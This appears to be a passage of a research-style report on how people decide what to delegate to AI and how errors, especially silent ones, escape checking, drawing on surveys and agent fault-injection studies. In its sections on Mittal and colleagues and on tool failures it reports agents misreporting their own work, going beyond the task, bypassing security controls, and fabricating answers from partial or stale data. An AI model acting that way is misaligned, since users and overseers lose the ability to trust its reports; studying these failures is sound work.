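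### Why a rational worker may delegate too much

The calculation so far assumes that the person who checks the work also bears the loss from an error. In practice, a worker usually checks the work while an employer bears most of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models what a worker will do in this situation.

The worker chooses *d*, the probability of delegating a task, and *s*, the effort to spend on checking, both between 0 and 1. The worker completes the task correctly by hand with probability *w*, and the AI does so with probability *a*. Checking catches an AI error with probability φ(*s*), after which the worker redoes the task by hand. The task can therefore succeed because the worker does it correctly, because the AI does it correctly, or because the worker catches the AI's error and corrects it:

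success = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

If manual work costs the worker *C* and checking costs *V*(*s*), the expected cost of the worker's effort is:

cost = (1 − d)C + d[V(s) + (1 − a)φ(s)C]

The full model includes the AI's running cost, which Huang and colleagues set to zero in their main example. In that example, the worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Compared with a success, a failure leaves the worker 14 units worse off and the employer 26. The employer also counts 30 percent of the worker's effort as its own loss.

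The next table gives the results of these equations for a worker whose manual work costs 2 units. The last row is for a skilled checker, who catches 54 percent of the AI's errors at the most worthwhile level of effort.

| Way of working | Success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegated, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated, checked by a good checker | 79% | 4.0 | 8.3 |

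A good checker will choose the third option, which is also best for the employer. A poor checker will delegate without checking. This saves 2 units of effort but raises the chance of a failure that loses the worker 14 units by 10 percentage points, an average loss of 1.4. The worker therefore gains 0.6, while the employer loses 2.0. In this example, a worker who would catch less than about 25 percent of the AI's errors even at full effort does not check at all.

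The model assumes that workers know exactly how accurate the AI is, so this worker over-delegates only because the worker and the employer stand to lose different amounts, not because of complacency or bias. Complacency would be an additional problem.

#### Sharp switches

The model also predicts sudden changes in behavior. For any fixed amount of checking, the value to the worker is linear in *d*, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, unless the two are equally good. Deming's rule calls for inspecting all parts or none for the same reason.

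A poor checker switches from manual work to unchecked delegation when the cost of manual work reaches 1.4 units. A small increase in that cost, perhaps from a slightly longer form, could therefore cut the success rate from 75 to 65 percent. Huang and colleagues also added a cost of relying on AI that grows with the square of *d*. Some workers then delegated only part of their work, but the employer still incurred losses.

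A more accurate AI system can make results worse. Suppose a worker is bad at checking the AI's output, and doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort. When the AI is 65 percent accurate, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70 percent, the same worker delegates without checking, and their success rate falls to 70 percent. Workers who were already delegating do better with the improved AI, so the overall effect depends on how many workers switch to delegating.

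Overestimating the AI has a similar effect. If this worker believes the original AI is right 70 percent of the time, they delegate without checking and succeed only 65 percent of the time. Silent errors could cause this belief.

Workers may also delegate without checking because they lack the time to do the work themselves or check the AI's output carefully. If the employer can observe how much workers check, paying them for it makes more of them check, but the payments reduce the employer's gain.

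Huang and colleagues apply the model to 38 X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of cases, the AI alone in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5 percent. They estimate that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors, and under the model, this clinician should work without the AI.

This illustrates how to use the model but does not test it. The researchers removed cases in which the clinician had overridden a correct AI answer, which their equations do not allow for. They also subtracted the estimated time spent on the computer interface, because the clinician took longer with the AI than without it. The predicted value of delegation depends heavily on that adjustment.

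### What changes when errors reveal themselves

Huang and colleagues assume that φ(0) = 0, meaning that a worker who makes no effort to check detects no errors. None of the eight extensions in their paper relaxes this assumption. It fits an error like a wrong source line, which a worker has to check to find, but not a script that crashes, because the worker sees the failure without checking.

If a share *r* of the AI's errors reveal themselves, the probability of detection becomes:

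r + (1 − r)φ(s)

Without checking, a worker now detects a share *r* of the errors instead of none. The table gives the results for unchecked delegation, again assuming that manual work costs the worker 2 units.

| Share of errors that reveal themselves | Success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 5% | 66% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 73% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
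| 90% | 89% | 5.8 | 10.9 |

Manual work is worth 6.9 to the employer, so unchecked delegation harms the employer only if fewer than about 30 percent of errors are self-revealing. Above that share, the worker and the employer both prefer unchecked delegation to manual work. The AI's accuracy is 65 percent in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from errors that the worker notices without trying and then corrects.

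The gain is probably larger for real scripts, because in the model the worker must redo the whole task by hand after an error, whereas the analyst's missing column took only a minute to fix.

When more errors reveal themselves, there is also less reason to check for silent ones, because there are fewer to find. Once more than about 79 percent of errors reveal themselves, even the good checker in the earlier example stops checking. At 90 percent, the employer would still benefit from some checking by that worker, but by less than 0.2 units. The model treats all undetected errors as equally harmful, so it would understate this benefit if silent errors were the most harmful.

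Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that whole economies may delegate too much to AI. They expect automation to keep getting cheaper as computing power grows, while limits on human time keep verification expensive. This would create a growing "Runaway Risk Zone" of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms would profit from using unverified AI for this work, while others would bear much of the risk.

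Huang and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and their model sorts work into zones based only on whether it can be automated and verified. In the extended version of the model, work that is impractical to verify may still be safe to delegate if most of its errors are self-revealing. The risk would then come mainly from work whose errors are both silent and harmful.

Catalini and colleagues also suggest that AI caught on early in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could verify these in seconds. This is doubtful for chat, since users in the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied let many apparent failures pass without comment.

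### Deciding without exact figures

These calculations depend on *r* and *L*, which people rarely know. To measure *r*, they would need to count the errors that nobody noticed. Exact figures are scarce even for industrial equipment. The 61508 Association warns that the failure rates of similar components often differ from the norm by up to a factor of three in either direction.

Often a decision depends only on whether a value is above or below a threshold. Spending $5 to check a source line pays if more than about one line in 360 contains a silent error. The analyst does not need to know *p* and *r* separately, since auditing a sample of lines would measure the rate of silent errors directly. If the analyst finds one error in the first 50 lines, a more precise estimate is unlikely to change the decision.

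*L* is harder to estimate because a few very large losses can dominate the average. If one undetected error in a thousand costs $1 million, it adds $1,000 to *L*, but someone who has seen only a few dozen undetected errors has probably never seen one that large. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin a company or kill someone. People may then reasonably insist on a check that costs more than the formula justifies.

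#### When silent errors are the serious ones

The relevant figure is the average loss from silent errors, which may differ from the average for all errors. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate 23 kinds of failure from written scenarios. Each participant rated five kinds on scales from 1 to 5, including how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Kinds of failure rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. For example, bypassing security controls had an average severity of 4.24, the highest reported, and was among the failures rated hard to notice.

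If the same is true of the analyst's scripts, using an average loss would understate their expected cost. If silent errors cost $5,000 each instead of $2,000, the script's expected cost would rise from $21.80 to $51.80, more than the cost of the unchecked source line.

Severity ratings are an uncertain measure of such losses. Participants may have assumed that a failure would be serious because it seemed hard to notice. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did those who had not, and as easier to notice than did those who merely thought it plausible. This may be because people know only about the failures they noticed. The ratings also did not always match the amount of work lost. Two participants gave failures the lowest severity rating even though they had thrown away the agent's work, and one had redone it.

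#### What rough scores can do

Engineers who lack exact figures often use scores. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and difficulty of detection (Wheeler 2011, *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*). A 10 for detection means the failure is impossible to detect in advance. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000 and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

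The severity, likelihood and detection scores roughly correspond to *L*, *p* and (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*), the share of errors that go undetected. A team might score the script 7 for severity, 6 for likelihood and 2 for detection, for a product of 84. It might score the unchecked source line 7, 4 and 9, for a product of 252. The method and the cost formula both rank the source line first, but its score is three times the script's, while its expected cost is 1.7 times as high.

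The ratio is unreliable because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nothing makes it exactly twice as bad. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, therefore calls multiplying them mathematically invalid. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed". Its objections include gaps in the scale, identical results for very different failures, and uneven sensitivity to small changes:

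- Only 120 of the 1,000 possible numbers can actually occur.
- Scores of 10, 1 and 6 give 60, and so do scores of 2, 10 and 3. The first could describe a $1 million error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks and goes undetected half the time, for an expected loss of $50 per task. The second could describe a $50 error that occurs in half of all tasks and goes undetected a fifth of the time, for an expected loss of $5.
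- Raising the detection score by one point adds 100 to the result if the other two scores are 10, but only 1 if they are both 1.

Another weakness of the detection score for delegation is that it treats an error that stops the script the same as one that an analyst would find by opening both surveys. If the analyst never opens them, the score is too low. A team could avoid this by scoring the work as people actually do it, or by scoring errors that reveal themselves separately from those that a planned check should catch.

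Despite similar criticisms, *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a well-structured way to rank possible failures and plan how to control them. The detection score is especially useful for delegation because a team has to consider how anyone would notice each error in order to assign it, which a list of error rates does not require.

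Rough estimates in dollars and percentages avoid the problem of multiplying ranks. The analyst could round the error rate, the silent share and the loss to the nearest power of ten, then multiply them. The script has an expected loss of $10 (10 percent × 10 percent × $1,000), and so does the source line (1 percent × 100 percent × $1,000). The estimates are too coarse to choose between these two tasks, but they can identify a task that justifies far more checking than either. For example, an intelligence report with the same rates as the source line but a possible loss of $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000.

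## How practitioners choose what to hand over

In interviews, people who use AI at work say they choose what to delegate by rules of thumb rather than by calculations like these. The most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts.

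Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it. The survey did not define "fully delegate", so some people may have counted only work that needs no checking, while others included work that needs a quick look. The lowest of the five bands offered was 0 to 20 percent, so the result also combines people who could delegate nothing with people who could delegate a fifth of their work.

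In the interviews, staff said they tended to give Claude a task if:

- checking the result takes little effort compared with producing it
- the task is self-contained, so Claude needs to know little about the rest of the project
- the quality of the code matters little, as in research code that they will soon throw away
- the task is repetitive or dull (respondents said they would not have enjoyed 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work)
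- they know little about the area and the task does not seem complex
- writing the prompt is quicker than doing the work, which one engineer doubted for anything under ten minutes.

They mostly kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organization.

In the cost formula, low stakes reduce the loss from an undetected error, while dull or unfamiliar work is more of a burden to do by hand. Only the first criterion concerns noticing errors, and it covers how easy the output is to check, not whether errors reveal themselves. The source line under the analyst's chart would meet this criterion, although its errors are silent.

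These are the views of people at one AI company about its own product. The survey form asked for their names, which Anthropic acknowledges may have made the answers more favorable. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and they may have been unusually keen on Claude. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to what engineers could delegate now. The engineers' reasons for choosing what to delegate may be less outdated.

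### Familiar and unfamiliar work

Delegating work in an unfamiliar area conflicts with delegating work that is easy to verify, because people who know little about an area can't easily judge the result. Anthropic's staff limited the risk by choosing unfamiliar tasks that seemed simple, but people may also misjudge the difficulty of a task in an area they don't know.

Some of the staff used Claude to save time on work at the edges of their expertise. Others preferred to use it in areas they knew well, where they could verify the output. Some did both, giving Claude firm directions in familiar areas and asking it for options elsewhere. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem that only someone with experience would have recognized. One respondent to *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software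 Engineering* (2026), a survey of software engineering researchers, was stricter, saying that AI "must be used by people who can already perform those tasks effectively".

That rule seems too strict, because a person can know what a result should look like without knowing how to produce it. One Anthropic employee used Claude for problems with Git, a program that tracks versions of code, without knowing Git well. If Claude fails to fix such a problem, the next command will probably fail too. A security flaw gives no such sign, so the person needs expertise to notice it.

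A later and much larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives some support to this distinction. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could be rated an expert for specifying the rules that a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and catching a case it got wrong.

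| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

The comparison adjusts for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user had a software-related job. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject may be nearly as useful as mastery. A background in programming mattered less. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in 34 percent of sessions that produced code, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

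A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change to the code) that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. A silent error can occur alongside any of these. If the shop owner from DAPLab's example had thanked Claude for the discount code and saved it, the session would have counted as a verified success despite the overcharge. Anthropic notes that it could not observe what happened to the work afterwards.

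The expertise ratings may also exaggerate the benefit of expertise. A user who asks Claude to run tests may be rated more expert for it, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. The study is good evidence that people who know the subject are more likely to reach a result they accept, but it can't measure how many silent errors they let through.

Some of Anthropic's staff worried that delegating coding to Claude would erode the skills they need to supervise it, because they would get less practice. A few did some tasks by hand to maintain those skills.

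### Reasons in other professions

Scientists often mention how much work it takes to check AI output. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), Anthropic built an AI interviewer that questioned 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. Anthropic reports that trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79 percent of the interviews with scientists. A mathematician said that, including the time spent verifying the output, the work took about as long as it did without AI. The scientists mostly used AI for literature reviews, coding and writing, and kept hypotheses and experiments for themselves.

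This division depends more on how important the work is than on how visible the errors are, since literature reviews offer many chances for silent errors. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) studied 15 researchers who thought aloud while exploring papers with AI tools. Ten of them restricted AI to low-stakes or supporting tasks, such as getting an overview of a field. They described problems that included correct information with the wrong source, which is the analyst's source-line error, and real papers unrelated to the claim. Eight of the 15 checked names, years and citations by hand, often more than once.

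Boredom seems to matter more in journalism. Newsrooms mainly use generative AI for routine jobs such as transcribing interviews, according to research reviewed in *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, reports that only 7.7 percent of respondents used generative AI to work with data, but that journalists would like to because the work is tedious. A wrong number is easy to miss in this kind of work. Dutch journalists interviewed for *On Controlled Change* (2025) worried that AI would erode verification.

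The New York Times gave its reporters rules that come closer to delegating according to how easily errors can be detected. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes an AI agent that the newspaper built to search the Epstein files, released in January 2026. The newspaper told reporters not to trust the agent's statistical claims and to verify its findings against the documents it cited. A reporter can open a cited document in seconds, whereas checking a count might mean going through the whole collection. Checking every citation still won't reveal a relevant document that the agent failed to find, so that error remains silent.

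There is more evidence about what goes wrong when lawyers use AI than about how they choose what to delegate. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85 percent of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify legal research. Yet some citations still go unverified, even though they are easy to check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) recounts that since late 2022, courts have penalized lawyers, and people representing themselves, for citing cases that don't exist or don't support the argument. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool by Westlaw, a legal research service, without confirming them.

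The evidence on clinicians is even more limited. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians accepted some parts of an AI system's treatment recommendations and rejected or postponed others, but this concerns advice rather than delegation. Some of the healthcare workers, lawyers and accountants in Anthropic's interviews could not use AI at work, so they had no personal choice about what to delegate.

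Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from travel booking to emotional support, with each person rating nine. People wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Trust may partly reflect how easily people think they would notice an error, but the survey doesn't separate the two.

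### What people do with the output

People's accounts of how they use AI do not always match the records. In Anthropic's interviews, 35 percent of professionals said AI mainly performed tasks for them rather than working with them, but 49 percent of the tasks in its records of Claude conversations were of this kind. The samples differed, and people may revise the output after a conversation ends, so the gap only weakly suggests that people delegate more than they think.

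Accounts of specific occasions are more informative than general preferences. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) reports 527 such accounts, collected in mid-2025 from scientists who program, most of them at US universities. Each scientist described one recent task, how they used AI for it, and how they decided the result was acceptable. Of the 506 whose accounts were clear enough to classify, 53 percent mentioned running the code, 19 percent reading it, 3 percent using automated tests and 2 percent having another person review it.

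The table shows how often running the code was the only check that scientists mentioned.

| Task | Accounts | Only ran the code |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and merging data | 121 | 21% |
| Debugging | 88 | 35% |
| Mathematical and scientific computing | 59 | 12% |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 13% |

The scientists evidently adapted their checks somewhat to the task. When they debug, running the code at least shows whether the original error message is gone. In the 100 accounts of making charts, the most common check was looking at the chart, and one scientist called the result "literally visually validated". Looking is a reasonable way to check a change of color, but it would miss a wrong source line.

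Scientists also gave AI tasks with silent errors. Preparing data was the most common task, and a merged table can look fine even when 300 households are missing. They used AI for this work because the data were complicated or they didn't know the software library, not because the results were easy to check. Some created a reference to check the results against. One made two small files with obvious answers and ran the code on them.

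Scientists' confidence in their ability to evaluate the output had no detectable relationship with which checks they reported or how many. That confidence correlated more closely with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task (0.30). O'Brien and colleagues do not conclude that trust replaced checking, because respondents may have left some checks out of their short written answers. One respondent did admit to reading less of the code as it grew longer and more complicated, which is when reading it would be most useful.

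O'Brien and colleagues also cite an observational study of 22 professional data analysts, who first checked what steps the AI had taken and then examined the data once something looked wrong. If that is typical, analysts can miss a silent error because nothing prompts them to examine the data.

*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI, which asked a representative sample of 1,106 US workers about ten common tasks. Workers reported using 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworking or redoing 5 percent. These figures don't measure how much workers check AI's output, because someone can check a document carefully and find nothing to change. A fifth of workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor, most commonly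 data analysis.

Experiencing failures does not seem to put people off delegating. The 73 users of AI agents in the study by Mittal and colleagues said they were more willing to delegate again after failures they had experienced than after failures they could only imagine. When they noticed a failure, they most often changed their instructions. When they found that an agent had misreported its own work, they tended to start checking by hand. One participant, who found that an agent had gone beyond the task, now reads every change to the code instead of trusting the agent's summary.

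### Valuable work that is hard to check

Delegating only work that is easy to check could mean giving up much of the benefit of AI. Feng and Liu (2026) argue in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* that "the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify". To check a long script, a person has to work out what its author was trying to do, then follow each step and decide whether any departure matters. People who write the script themselves gain that understanding as they work. Feng and Liu expect the problem to get worse as the reasoning behind a piece of work gets deeper. Their article is a perspective piece without data, but the scientists who said that checking took as long as doing the work describe the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science, because agents produce more ideas than people can test.

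Suppose the analyst has three jobs, and that prompting the AI and repairing its errors take no time:

| Job | Hours by hand | Hours to check fully | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format a chart | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Write code to merge two surveys | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Choose and run a statistical analysis | 10 | 8 | 2 |

If the analyst delegates only jobs that take at most a tenth as long to check as to do, the AI just formats the chart, which saves 0.9 hours. Delegating and checking all three jobs would save 5.9 hours, so an analyst who follows this rule misses about 85 percent of the possible saving.

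Most of that loss comes from refusing to delegate jobs that take a moderate amount of time to check. The statistical analysis, which is the hardest to check, contributes only two hours. If checking a job takes as long as doing it, delegating it with a full check saves no time, so nothing is lost by a rule against delegating it. The analyst could save all ten hours only by skipping the check and accepting the risk of silent errors. So Feng and Liu's argument is a better objection to a strict cutoff than to considering how long checking takes.

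The analyst can also delegate only part of the job. Suppose that choosing the statistical method takes four of the ten hours and writing the code takes six. If the analyst chooses the method and delegates only the code, they don't have to reconstruct the AI's reasons for choosing a method. Testing the code on a small dataset with a known answer might take two hours, so the saving would rise from two hours to four. Claude Code users already divide work in roughly this way. In the study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

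Splitting a task has limits because every part can pass its check while the whole fails. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) examines AI systems for financial research and distinguishes retrieving information from using it. An AI analyst may find the right passage in a company's report, which a person can easily confirm, but then reach a judgment without using it. Splitting also takes time. Anthropic staff sometimes did a task themselves because explaining the background to Claude would have taken too long.

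Practitioners can also delegate a first draft. This helps if they then work through the content, because rewriting a paragraph or an analysis requires them to think about what it should contain. In the Epoch AI survey, however, workers used most outputs with only minor edits or none. A draft used after a few wording changes needs the same checks as any other delegated work.

Drafts and rough analyses can be worth having without a full check if nobody will rely on them. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, including exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. If an engineer uses a rough analysis only to decide which idea to test properly, an error in it may waste an afternoon, but the test should prevent a false conclusion.

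For repeated work, a better check may be worth building. If the analyst spends eight hours writing a program that compares each merged file with published totals, and the program cuts each check from three hours to half an hour, then by the fourth merge it has saved more time than it took to write. For a single merge, writing it would waste time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly distinguishes tasks with automatic checks, which people can delegate with little trust, from open-ended research, which needs either a trusted agent or expensive oversight.

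### Why people delegate more than they used to

Anthropic's staff called the boundary of what they delegate a "moving target", and their records show that it changed quickly between February and August 2025. Over that period, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while user messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of transcripts in which staff used Claude for design or planning rose from 1 to 10 percent, although staff said they still kept most of that work for themselves.

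Anthropic estimated that the share of jobs in which AI can do at least a quarter of the tasks rose from 36 percent in early 2025 to 49 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, roughly half thought AI could handle 30 percent or more of their tasks, according to figures in The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*.

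Better error detection by users probably doesn't explain most of this. Design flaws are no easier to see than before, and users who send fewer messages while the agent takes more actions probably see less of the work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, data analysis and writing grew from about 10 to 20 percent of Claude Code sessions, although errors in such work are often silent. Some of this growth may come from new kinds of users, since managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups.

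Fewer errors are a more plausible cause. Over the same seven months, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. Mittal and colleagues found a similar trend in Reddit posts about AI agents. From January 2025 to June 2026, failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31 to 21 percent of reported failures, while complaints about agents that wasted resources or kept running without progress became more common. They suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users responded by delegating larger tasks. Both sets of figures are shares, so they don't show how often agents failed.

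Detectability may still have mattered in coding, by helping the agent instead of the user. If agents fix the faults that produce error messages, as in the astrophysics experiment, fewer sessions need to be about broken code, even if the agents' first attempts are no better.

An apparently good record can also lead people to delegate more. One engineer at Anthropic compared Claude to Google Maps, which the engineer first used only for unfamiliar routes but now follows every day, trusting "that it considered all options". However, a bad design may go unnoticed for years, unlike a bad route, which the driver can notice by arriving late.

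In law, people kept delegating to AI even though errors did not steadily fall. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent decline in false legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has released better models since. Over the period studied, courts had more to check because they received more filings, with more citations in each. Automatic checkers had the most trouble detecting misrepresentations of real sources, which were also the errors most likely to distort a case. Neither better detection nor falling error rates explains why lawyers relied on AI for this work, and the time it saved them is a likelier reason.

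## How agents handle visible and invisible failures

As the astrophysics experiment suggested, an agent that runs its own code tends to fix the errors that produce a message and leave the silent ones. Most of the errors that reach a person may therefore be silent.

Suppose an agent's first draft of an analysis contains 15 self-revealing errors and 5 silent ones. The agent runs the code, reacts to what happens, and fixes 90 percent of the self-revealing errors and 10 percent of the silent ones. On average, 1.5 self-revealing errors and 4.5 silent ones remain. The analyst receives work with 6 errors instead of 20, but the share of errors that are silent has risen from 25 to 75 percent.

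This is a selection effect, because the repairs determine which errors survive. If the agent fixes a share *a* of the self-revealing errors and a share *b* of the silent ones, then:

silent-to-revealing ratio after repair = ratio before × (1 − b)/(1 − a)

In the example, the ratio of silent to self-revealing errors rises ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1. An agent that fixed 99 percent of the self-revealing errors would leave fewer errors in total, but about 97 percent of those left would be silent. An analyst who sees only the finished script also doesn't see the crashes that came before it, and several in a row might have been a sign that the agent had misunderstood the survey files.

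In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested fixes for agents whose tools fail. They gave five agents 120 scenarios, each with one fault in a tool's response. The weakest agent, which used a Llama model, passed as few as 3 of 10 scenarios in which a tool timed out. When they made it retry failed calls, it passed all 10. With out-of-date data, it passed only 3 or 4 of 10 whatever fix they tried. An agent can recognize a timeout and retry the call, but out-of-date data looks like a normal result.

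The five agents passed 92 percent of scenarios with faults such as timeouts and denied permission, but only about 48 percent of those with old, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one of the bad-data scenarios, a user asked for India's most recent population figure and the tool returned the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion. Three of the agents presented it as current, although the tool's response included the year. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and treat the difference in pass rates as a hypothesis.

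### Noticing with and without an error message

Kraishan deliberately broke agents' tools to measure how much an error message helps. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel-booking services and similar settings, for a total of 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool failed once, usually early, and then worked normally, so the agent could still finish the task.

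An AI judge read the tool's result and what the agent wrote next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told which results were faulty.

| Result from the tool | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Successful call, no fault | 26.8% |

The last row shows how often agents reported problems when nothing was wrong. Some of the 58.8 percent must therefore be false alarms that happened to coincide with a wrong value. If agents raise false alarms equally often when a value is wrong, the wrong value prompted a reaction in only about 44 percent of the trials without a false alarm.

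The three kinds of error message produced almost identical rates, between 91.2 and 91.6 percent, although each required a different response. An agent can recognize an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to notice a wrong value, it has to compare that value with something else. For example, it might compare a car's fuel level with the size of its tank.

These figures are based on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it counts as having missed it. The judge agreed with a human reader in 86 percent of the cases that both labeled.

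Wrong values had little effect on the records that agents left behind. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3 percent of the time, and runs with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9 percent. But the measure does not cover what the agent told the user, so it misses cases where an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it without changing the account.

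Agents also did not always solve the problems they noticed. For any given kind of fault, agents that noticed it were somewhat more likely to recover, but part of this difference came from which models noticed more often. In trials with one pair of models, Kraishan found that adding an instruction to check every tool result did not improve detection.

### Partial data and denied access

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tracked agents through to their final answers in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their test environment used real files, databases and a local web server, with nine types of fault. Each of the 30 tasks had another route to the correct answer. Four agents, using Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, made 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

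Claude Opus 5.5 graded each answer against the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result. Overall, 45.6 percent of answers were correct, 17.3 percent fabricated and 37.1 percent honest failures. The table shows six of the nine types of fault.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
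|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| File access denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run with partial data, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added up their revenue and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750. Calling this answer "fabricated" is harsh, because the agent correctly added up the rows it had but wrongly assumed that it had all of them. An agent that cannot open the file has no rows to add up, and usually reports that it could not open it.

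The 38.3 percent figure probably understates the danger of partial data, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault took effect, it did not change the result. For example, the tool sometimes had only one row to return.

Denied access is safer than partial data mainly because agents usually don't answer after a denial. When they did answer, they were wrong about 70 percent of the time, compared with about half the time after partial data. A user who doesn't know about the denial can't tell such an answer from a good one.

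A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the content of the tool's reply causes the difference. Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2 percent of runs after partial data, 19.8 percent after a valid but empty result, and 16.0 percent after a message that the data was unavailable. The gap in fabrication rates between partial data and the "unavailable" message was 25 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4 but only 4 for the smaller Llama model.

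With lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated 7.0 percent of their answers, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried at most once. In 91 percent of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call no more than once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it.

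The paper also concludes that the type of fault matters more than the model, although the type of fault explained only about 6 percent of the variation in fabrication, compared with 4 percent for the model. Still, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated 5.5 percent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 19.0 percent, even though the two were correct about equally often.

An empty result is harder for an agent to interpret because it can mean that nothing matched or that the lookup failed. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four older models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families empty, incomplete or malformed results marked as successful. In 56.6 percent of 396 valid responses, the agents presented these results as real findings. This category is broad enough to include telling a user that no profile data is available, which might prompt some users to look again.

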